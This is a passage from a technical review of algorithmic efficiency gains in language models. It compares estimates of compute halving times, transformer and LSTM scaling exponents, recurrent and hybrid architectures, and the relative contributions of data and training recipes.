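The figure depends on some details of the training runs. AlexNet almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would reduce the gain to a factor of 30. Smoothing the later networks' learning-rate schedules often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. The calculation also starts with AlexNet and leaves out the ideas that made it possible, so Hernandez and Brown thought 44 might be far too low. They found faster progress in translation, where a transformer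 matched a recurrent system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

### Fitting a trend to published language models

Few old language models are good enough to compare directly with new ones, so Ho and colleagues estimated the trend statistically. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard tests, Penn Treebank and two made from Wikipedia articles. About 231 of the models had the necessary information on loss, date, parameters and training data.

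Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula, to which they added a term for time:

L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which parameters and data become more effective. If h is 0.7, for example, a given amount of text has the same effect as about twice as much text did a year earlier. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every (ln 2)/(g + h) years.

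Erdil and Besiroglu had developed this approach for image recognition. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Direct counting on the same kind of task gave a slower halving time of 16 months, which is within that interval.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits the irreducible loss, E, because the data could not determine it. The estimates changed between the preprint of March 2024 and the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year:

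| Estimate | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred fit | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3–11.3) |
| Halving time, several fits combined | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain from the transformer | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3–45.7) | 9.6× (90% interval 4.3–34.5) |
| Total gain, 2014 to 2023 | about 22,000× | about 22,000× |

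Both abstracts give a halving time of about 8 months, but the preprint gives a 95% interval of 5–14 months, while the later version gives a 90% interval of 2–22 months, which is wider despite the lower confidence level. The narrower range is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the preprint's interval. The wider interval corresponds to 1.5 to 64 times a year.

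### How much the 22,000 can bear

The total of 22,000 comes from extending a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years, which gives 14.4 halvings, or a factor of 2^14.4. Small changes in the halving time therefore have a large effect on the total. The preprint's preferred 8.4 months would give about 7,400, and the conference version's 6.1 months would give more than 200,000. The total would be roughly 190 at one end of the preprint's 95% interval and roughly 17 million at the other.

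Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They note that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and that some innovations may help only at large scale. Progress was slower when they directly compared models of similar quality. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 transformer, halved every 11.7 months, and for a second group of models it halved every 16.6 months. These rates equal efficiency gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year, and both are within the wider interval.

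The cost of matching GPT-2 gives another rough check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while the small open project nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes attributes about a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 over seven years. A halving time of 8 months would give a factor of about 1,450. The comparison is loose, because it uses dollars and test scores instead of operations and loss, and larger models may have gained more.

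### Scale and the transformer in the same data

The study that produced the 22,000 figure also supports the view that scale mattered most. Ho and colleagues note that physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60–95% of recent performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

They calculated these shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among factors that work together. For each factor, it averages the reduction in predicted perplexity over every order in which the factors could be added. In the conference version, better algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 24% from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and 5% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. The share fell because spending on compute grew faster, and the fits show no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress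 after 2018.

To estimate the transformer's contribution, the team added a term that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. The best-fitting value was 5.4%, which corresponds in their model to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 8.4 at 10²² FLOP. They describe this as nearly two years of progress. The conference version's summary still gives the preprint's interval of 3 to 46.

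In Ho and colleagues' fit, a 5.4% reduction in loss is equivalent to 9.6 times the compute, but at the 2020 rate it is equivalent to only about 3 times. This is because loss falls about half as fast with compute in their fit as in the 2020 experiments, so matching a given improvement through scale alone takes far more compute. Ho and colleagues also didn't control for context length, although they note that longer contexts might favour the transformer more.

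The same data can't show how fast the field would have progressed without the transformer. When Ho and colleagues left transformers out of the fit, the preprint's central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative halving time means efficiency got worse.

### Differences between laboratories in the same year

In the formula, the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, which amounts to assuming that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, depending on whether the laboratories with the best algorithms use more or less data than their rivals.

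Suppose developers with better algorithms also use more data, perhaps because good engineering teams are good at both. Their models have a low loss for two reasons, but the fit includes only the amount of data and attributes the whole effect to it. This overstates the effect of extra data, so the improvement over time looks equivalent to a smaller increase in data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

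A company with better algorithms may instead use a smaller dataset, because it can beat its competitors without paying for more data. The method then underestimates the effect of data, so each year's improvement looks equivalent to a huge increase in data and the estimate of progress is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. With true progress of 45% a year, the method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

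Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. They obtained a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments on Chinchilla-style models give about 0.37. Calculating the rate involves dividing by this exponent, so he suggests, as a first pass, that the estimate could be nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole trend would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years and reduce the total efficiency gain over nine years from a factor of 22,000 to about 3.

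That correction is probably too large. The exponent of 0.37 comes from a fit with an irreducible loss. Ho and colleagues left that term out, which makes any exponent smaller. The 2020 data exponent of 0.095 also comes from a fit without the term, and comparing 0.04 with it suggests an overestimate by a factor of about 2.4, a halving time of 19 months and a total gain of about 70-fold. This calculation is also rough, because the models and texts differ, but it shows that the total depends heavily on an exponent that the historical data determine poorly.

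### Trend lines through a few models

A simpler method, which doesn't use the formula, is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to their compute over time. The slope is the rate of progress at that level. The method's weakness is that each line may depend on a handful of models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this method to scores on a combined index of benchmarks. Its weighted average across ability levels was about 60× per year, with weights that its author, Aaron Scher, chose by judgement. Removing two data points lowered the average to about 44×, according to the online discussion of the post. The median across levels was 16×, and at one level the line implied 30,000× per year.

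Comparing two models released close together can produce even stranger results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The difference in compute actually reflects different choices that two companies made at about the same time.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, so that they could compare models that had no benchmarks in common. Their main estimate, as reported by Epoch AI, is that reaching a given ability takes about six times less training compute each year. When they drew lines through individual models instead, the estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times less compute each year.

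### The choice of test

These newer studies measure benchmark scores, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured loss. Both measures have problems. Published losses come from models that use different tokenizers and prepare text differently, and researchers may have gradually adopted conventions that make their results look better. Ho and colleagues think the measured improvement is too large for this to explain.

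Benchmarks measure something closer to usefulness, but companies can train specifically for them. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, expects this to exaggerate progress only a little, because models generalize beyond the tests. Ho also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On this one benchmark, that suggests efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

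*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates of efficiency gains, which range from about 1.1 to 3.2 times a year but don't all measure the same kind of efficiency. The highest is based on the prices of openly available models and concerns the cost of running a model, not training it. The lowest comes from controlled experiments and counts only scale-invariant gains.

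### The range of published estimates

Anson Ho's newsletter surveys the main estimates for language models, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based on the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The table adds the two image-recognition studies, with halving times converted to yearly rates.

| Study | What it held constant | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition accuracy | 1.7× | – |
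| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image-recognition performance | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of completed tasks | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Combined benchmark index | 16× | 2–200× |

Central estimates of efficiency gains for language models range from about 3 to about 20 times a year. The higher figure comes from an alternative method in the *Rosetta Stone* study. The uncertainty ranges in the newsletter's chart extend from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Anson Ho's best guess, which includes training after the initial text-prediction stage, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study, but still thinks progress of several times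 a year is likely because quite different methods support that conclusion.

The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several rely on overlapping sets of models and on outside guesses about how much compute companies used. The newsletter's best guess, a tenfold yearly gain, would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. According to the newsletter, the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data and scale-dependent gains may account for much of it.

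### What these totals include that the shape tests held fixed

Kaplan and colleagues varied a transformer's dimensions while keeping the data, the architecture family and most of the training recipe fixed. Studies of algorithmic progress instead fix a level of performance and let everything else change as it did historically, from the network's design to the quality of the training text. Ho and colleagues' formula has no term for the network's shape, so any benefit from better proportions is included in the time trend.

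Changing a transformer's shape at a fixed size probably accounts for a small part of the gains in language models. Moving from the 6-layer model to the 48-layer one in the 2020 comparison was worth at most about 1.8 times the compute. Even if the whole field had made that improvement, it would explain only about 6% of a 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's estimated 9.6-fold gain and the Chinchilla compute split's gain of up to 4-fold would together explain about 36%, and neither comes from changing a transformer's shape at a fixed size.

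In image recognition, a network's dimensions seem to have mattered more. Hernandez and Brown made one network 2.1 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy by shrinking its depth, width and image resolution together. They also cite evidence that enlarging these three in the right proportions can be at least 5 times more efficient than simpler ways of enlarging a network. These changes altered the size of the network and its input, so they are not directly comparable to the 2020 shape tests.

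The efficiency estimates are evidence against the broader claim that algorithmic details matter little. Even the low end of the 2024 study's range, 1.5 times a year, compounds to a factor of 38 in nine years.

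## Why transformers beat LSTMs, and whether the gap grows with scale

In Ho and colleagues' fit, the transformer's gain hardly changes with compute, because their formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. Some researchers who trained LSTMs and transformers side by side found that the transformer's lead starts small and widens as compute grows. If that is right, much of the measured algorithmic progress came from running transformers at larger scale.

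### A memory of fixed size

An LSTM layer of width 1,024 passes 2,048 numbers from one token to the next, half in its memory cell and half in its output, however long the text is. A transformer layer of the same width stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token in the context, or about two million numbers after 1,000 tokens. The LSTM must discard information before later text shows what was worth keeping, whereas the transformer can use what it stored for any token in the context at each prediction.

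In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings, while a network with a fixed-size state cannot copy more than the state can hold. For example, a state of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, and a random token from the 2020 vocabulary of 50,257 carries 15.6 bits. Even with perfect packing, such a state could not reproduce a random string of more than about 2,100 tokens. Ordinary text is easier to compress, but it contains surnames, telephone numbers and variable names that are nearly as unpredictable. Jelassi and colleagues also tested trained language models and found that transformers were far better at copying and retrieving information from the context than state space models, a modern kind of recurrent network.

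*Zoology* (2023) estimated how much this weakness worsens predictions on ordinary text. It compared 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which mix tokens through learned filters. The best convolutional designs were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than attention, and 82% of the gap came from poorer recall of information from earlier in the context. On a pure recall task, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolutional one with 1.4 billion. Adding attention to selected tokens closed 97.4% of the perplexity gap. The paper didn't test LSTMs directly, but it shows that weak recall can explain most of a difference in average loss.

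Transformers also train faster because they can process all the tokens in a passage at once, while LSTMs have to process them in order. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, consider this parallelism the transformer's key benefit. It shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so compute-equivalent gain doesn't count it. Comparisons in FLOP therefore understate the practical reasons for abandoning LSTMs.

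### How far back an LSTM looks

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested how much earlier text a trained LSTM uses. They removed, shuffled or replaced parts of the context and measured how much the loss rose. Removing everything more than 150 tokens back raised perplexity by only 1% on newspaper text, as did removing everything more than 250 tokens back on Wikipedia articles. Using larger networks or different training settings changed the loss, but the LSTMs still used about the same amount of context.

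Within that range, the LSTM kept less detail about older text. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with unrelated words did, so the LSTM was using the rough topic of the distant text and not its word order. It could repeat a word from the last 50 tokens on its own, but to copy one from further back it relied heavily on an added cache that stored earlier words separately.

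The need for context also varied by word. Predicting a determiner such as "the" required only the last ten tokens. Frequent words gained nothing from text more than 50 tokens back, while rare words needed more than 200 tokens of context. The datasets were small. The team also did not retrain the network on the altered contexts, so the measured losses are upper limits. The results still fit the 2020 plot, in which the LSTMs' loss levelled off within the first 100 tokens.

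### Whether a lead on late tokens is a small one

Describing the transformer as better "only on long contexts" understates how broadly its advantage applies, because late tokens are the majority in most training text. Tokens after the first hundred made up more than 90% of the 2020 contexts, and they make up almost 99% of a context of 8,192 tokens.

Even late in the context, most words can be predicted from their own sentence, as Khandelwal and colleagues found for determiners and frequent words. Long memory mainly helps predict a minority of tokens, such as a name introduced several pages earlier, so its benefit looks small when loss is averaged over all tokens. Those tokens matter a great deal to someone who asks a model about a contract or a computer program, so a modest difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in usefulness.

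Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with a context of only 128 tokens, and the transformers were still much more efficient. This suggests that long contexts are not the whole explanation for the transformers' advantage.

### Lines that spread apart

Gundlach and colleagues compared three networks on the same web text, with the same tokenizer:

| Network | Main features | Scaling exponent |
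|---|---|---|
| LSTM | One layer, with settings mostly from a strong 2017 recipe | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | Normalization after each block, sinusoidal position encoding, GeLU nonlinearity | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | Normalization before each block, rotary position encoding, SwiGLU nonlinearity | 0.093 |

The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million, including the vocabulary table. The team trained them on 40 tokens per parameter, which puts the runs at very roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, then fitted a line for each architecture to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute.

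To reach a loss of 5.3 nats, 3.4 above that floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4 nats, 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponent implies that the transformer's own compute grew about 27-fold between these two points. Its advantage over the LSTM therefore grew by a factor of 3.7, or about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

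The fitted lines for the two transformers were nearly parallel. They imply that the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the 2017-style one, although it used a different normalization, position encoding, nonlinearity and learning-rate schedule. Over seven orders of magnitude of compute, the small difference in exponents would double this gain, while the gain from LSTM to modern transformer would grow about 500-fold.

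### Small changes, one at a time and together

The team also ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component at a time. They estimated each gain from the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that every variant could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
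| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU nonlinearity instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the alternatives | under 1.05× |

The result for schedules agrees with the 2020 finding that reasonable schedules differ little. The other gains are large enough to matter, but they did not multiply when combined. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss from reversing four of the changes together, but the fitted lines showed a 1.33-fold loss. For the whole change from LSTM to modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

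Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the components depend on one another. Designers chose each part of a modern transformer to work with the rest, so putting back one old part hurts performance more than that part did in the original design. The researchers compare this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car. Adam is one example of this dependence, since it helps transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

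The size of this overlap is uncertain. When the team compared individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the modern transformer's combined gain over the 2017-style one was a factor of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The same method put its gain over the LSTM at 5.9. Under either method, multiplying the gains from separate ablations overstates the total, by a factor of about 1.3 to 3.7.

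### An account of 2012 to 2023

To explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. Their account has three factors:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer, with the 2020 compute split | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
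| Everything else in the total | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The transformer and the rebalancing together give a gain of about 1,309×, and the logarithm of 1,309 is 88% of the logarithm of the total gain, 3,360×. The remaining gain of 2.6× is close to the product of 1.33× from modernizing the transformer and about 2× from mixture of experts, which the team took from other studies.

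Rebalancing means switching from the compute split that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 to the one that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla formula, much as Ho and colleagues had, without training any models. Their calculation gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8× at 10²¹, 3.7× at the 2023 budget and about 7× at 10²³. The gain grows because the 2020 split gives larger models fewer training tokens per parameter.

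The 2020 paper found most training details unimportant, but its wasteful advice on model size came partly from details of its own training setup. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, showed this with more than 900 training runs. When they imitated the 2020 setup, the best model size grew as the 0.84 power of compute. Counting the operations of the final vocabulary step, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. A shorter warm-up for small models lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size lowered it to 0.50, which means that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay, but correcting that alone made little difference.

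The factor of 352 understates the gap between the LSTM and the transformer because it compares an LSTM with well-balanced training to a transformer that follows the 2020 advice. If both split compute well between model size and data, the LSTM would need about 1,300 times the transformer's compute. The architecture already had this extra advantage, and rebalancing the transformer's training recovered it.

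The total is much smaller for small models. At 5.3 nats, multiplying the measured 7.9-fold gain by other studies' estimates of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers gives about 76. The 2023 total of 3,360 leaves out datasets and tokenizers and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could account for the rest. The 22,000 is itself uncertain by orders of magnitude, so coming within a factor of 6.5 of it is weak confirmation.

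### The choice of reference model

When a gain grows with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, every model in the series has a twofold gain, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, the gain of the same models grows by about 63% a year.

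The 63% follows from the exponents and the growth of compute budgets. If compute rises about 3.5-fold in a year, the gain over the LSTM rises by a factor of 3.5 to the power (0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 1.63. This growth can continue without new inventions. The gain over a 2017-style transformer with the 2020 compute split would also grow, because rebalancing compute is worth more at larger scales. If all gains were the same at every scale, every reference model would give the same growth rate.

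Both growth rates are correct, but they measure different things. A company that still trained LSTMs would fall further behind each year, while one that already trains transformers gains nothing from this growth beyond the benefit of its larger budget.

### How much the small experiments can support

The 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, near the top of the measured range, the fitted lines give a gap of a little under 30 times between the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer. Extending the lines across five more orders of magnitude of compute multiplies that gap by nearly 50, to 1,300. The models were also weak. A loss of 5.3 nats is a perplexity of 200, and even 4.4 nats is a perplexity of about 81, while the largest models of 2020 had reached about 10.

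Small errors in the slopes change the total greatly at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents a quarter larger or smaller, a shift of about 0.006. With the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study, summarized for the ICML conference, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one. Gundlach and colleagues reported there that close to 90% of the logarithm came from scale-dependent changes, so that share has changed much less than the total. An even earlier summary by MIT FutureTech, the team's research group, put the share at 91% for the larger budgets of 2025.

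The LSTMs tested may also have been unrepresentative of LSTMs in general. In the largest one, the vocabulary table holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, whereas the largest transformer has more than half of its parameters in its layers. Widening such an LSTM mostly enlarges the table, so its slope may be a poor guide to LSTMs in which the recurrent part dominates. The transformers also grew from 1 layer to 16 as they widened, while the LSTMs kept a single layer. The team tried two-layer LSTMs, which had a higher loss at every size and a lower exponent, but a deeper LSTM with better tuning might still do better.

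Context length may have affected the gap. The LSTM was trained with a signal that reached back only 32 tokens, so it could not directly learn to store information for longer, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of context. But 128 tokens is too short for the long-range recall at which transformers do best. With several thousand tokens of context and a longer training signal for the LSTM, the gap might be larger or smaller.

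Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network, using short trial runs at 11 widths. They acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might exist, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Their transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues measured, but no comparable study confirms their LSTM exponent of 0.067.

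### Other evidence on slopes

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks and found that their loss fell with the amount of training data at almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. Going from two LSTM layers to four raised the loss by about 1.5% without changing the slope. Both designs are recurrent, so the result does not show that transformers share their exponent.

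The closest independent test comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on a corpus of 23,000 hours of audio to predict the next moments of recorded voice commands. They found a compute exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with the same irreducible loss for both. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the transformers' loss fell faster with compute, which implied that transformers would overtake LSTMs at larger scales.

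The speech results also show the gap growing with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text, but more slowly. By the same formula, five more orders of magnitude of compute would multiply the 2017-style transformer's gain by about 8 in speech and about 44 in text. The two figures need not match, because speech loss is a different quantity, but the comparison shows how much the 2023 total depends on one pair of exponents from one experiment.

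Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although others beat it at some sizes. The Performer, which replaces full attention with an approximation that needs less compute, lowered its loss by only 2.7% between its two largest tested sizes, while the ordinary transformer's loss fell by 8.4% between models of matching size. This is good evidence that architectures can improve at different rates as they grow, and that the best one in small tests may not be the best at larger scale. However, the study included no LSTM, and it trained every model for the same number of steps, which may not suit every size equally well.

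Sanderson and colleagues also classify the transformer as an advance whose benefits depend on compute, and they estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times, based on translation results published in 2017. In one comparison, a transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for an earlier system. The other comparison was with an ensemble of convolutional networks, which uses a lot of compute because it requires training several models. The estimate supports a large gain at one scale but does not measure how the gain changes with scale. For the claim that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale, Sanderson and colleagues rely on Droppo and Elibol.

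By contrast, the theory in *Neural Scaling Universality* holds that general features of language models, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, determine the exponents. Changes in design would then shift the lines without changing their slopes. The theory predicts a compute exponent of one-sixth, or 0.167, for the loss above the floor in large, well-trained models. Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had an exponent of only 0.093, so if the theory is right, they may not have reached the range where the predicted slope applies. *Neural Scaling Universality* tested its formulas only on families of transformers, so it is unclear whether a one-layer LSTM would follow them.

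### Recurrent networks that keep up

The strongest evidence that recurrence does not in itself make a language model worse comes from the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. Each of its heads stores a matrix, where the old LSTM stored a list of numbers. A head with keys and values of length 256 holds about 65,000 numbers in its state, compared with 512 for an old LSTM of that width. The xLSTM can also process chunks of training text in parallel, which removes much of the old LSTM's speed problem.

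Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. They mostly used contexts of 8,192 tokens. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at every compute budget. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper, but the study's size makes it far more informative about large models than the small LSTM experiments are.

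The two architectures had almost the same slope. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent for the whole loss was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM, and the difference was even smaller at most higher ratios. This is only weak evidence that the transformer would slowly catch up, because the differences are small and the fits do not subtract an irreducible loss.

The xLSTM had an advantage because it needs fewer operations per token, so a given compute budget can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model for each budget, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size had about the same loss. The xLSTM's lead grows with context length, because the number of operations attention uses to compare tokens rises with the square of the length.

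These results change the interpretation of the LSTM gap, because they show that a fixed-size state limits exact recall but does not by itself produce a much worse slope for average loss. The size of the state, how it is updated and how easily the model trains all seem to matter. However, Beck and colleagues measured only loss, and the work on copying shows that a recurrent network can match a transformer on average and still fail to retrieve a particular detail.

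Recent designs combine attention with recurrence. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted scaling laws to transformers, purely recurrent models, and hybrids that mix attention with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, at sizes from 60 million to 760 million parameters. It reports that the exponents were "statistically indistinguishable across architectures". The hybrid needed less data to reach a given loss because it had a lower data coefficient, which corresponds to a parallel shift of the scaling curve.

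| Study | Networks compared | Exponents | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM; transformers | 0.067; 0.089 and 0.093 | Text loss above the floor, by compute |
| Droppo and Elibol | LSTM; transformer | 0.167; 0.197 | Speech loss above the floor, by compute |
| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM; transformer | 0.047; 0.050 | Whole text loss, by compute |

The rows use different measures of loss, so losses can be compared only within a row. Both studies of older LSTMs found that loss fell faster with scale for the transformer. This suggests that the gap grew with scale for those networks, though its size at 2023 budgets is highly uncertain. Modern recurrent designs show little sign of such a gap in average loss.

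Hybrids usually keep some full attention because replacing all of it can create a memory bottleneck for recall, according to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) says that attention retrieves specific items while the recurrent part tracks a changing state. It gives as examples Qwen3-Next and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that replaces most attention layers with Gated DeltaNet.

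The approach has also reached the largest open models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) reported that a hybrid with a recurrent form of attention outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on both short and long contexts. The Chinese company Moonshot then used the same mechanism in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). Three of every four attention layers in K3 keep a fixed-size memory (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). Moonshot put the model's training efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, but a sparser mixture of experts, a better training recipe and better data also contributed to that gain.

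## How much comes from data and from small changes to the recipe

Moonshot's efficiency figure for Kimi K3 combines the effects of a new architecture, a new training recipe and new data, and most estimates of algorithmic progress also combine these effects. Patel and Han's experiment, published in September 2026, separated the effects of data and recipe by training models on different combinations of the two. In their small transformers, better data saved far more compute than better recipes.

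### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2, and differed in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, nonlinearity and initial weights. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb. The newer datasets draw on scrapes of the whole web, and some use a trained classifier to select text that should improve a model.

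They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, once each. To measure how much compute each change saved, they also drew scaling curves from runs at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs per point. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a single dataset would have favoured models trained on similar text.

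| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The two gains in the last row overlap heavily. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the joint rate of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But when two effects add in benchmark scores, their compute savings multiply only if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points for every combination of recipe and data. Here the savings overlap, as do those from the separate components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

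A recipe gain of 1.24 times a year halves the compute needed about every three years, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated a halving every eight months. Much of the difference comes from gains that the experiment left out. It started with GPT-2, after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and it used a good split of compute between model size and data even for the oldest recipe. Every model also used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, which excluded gains from better tokenizers and longer contexts.

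Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate. They searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to set the rate for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the rates its developers had published for small models. They warn that the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is probably larger than their error bars, because results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

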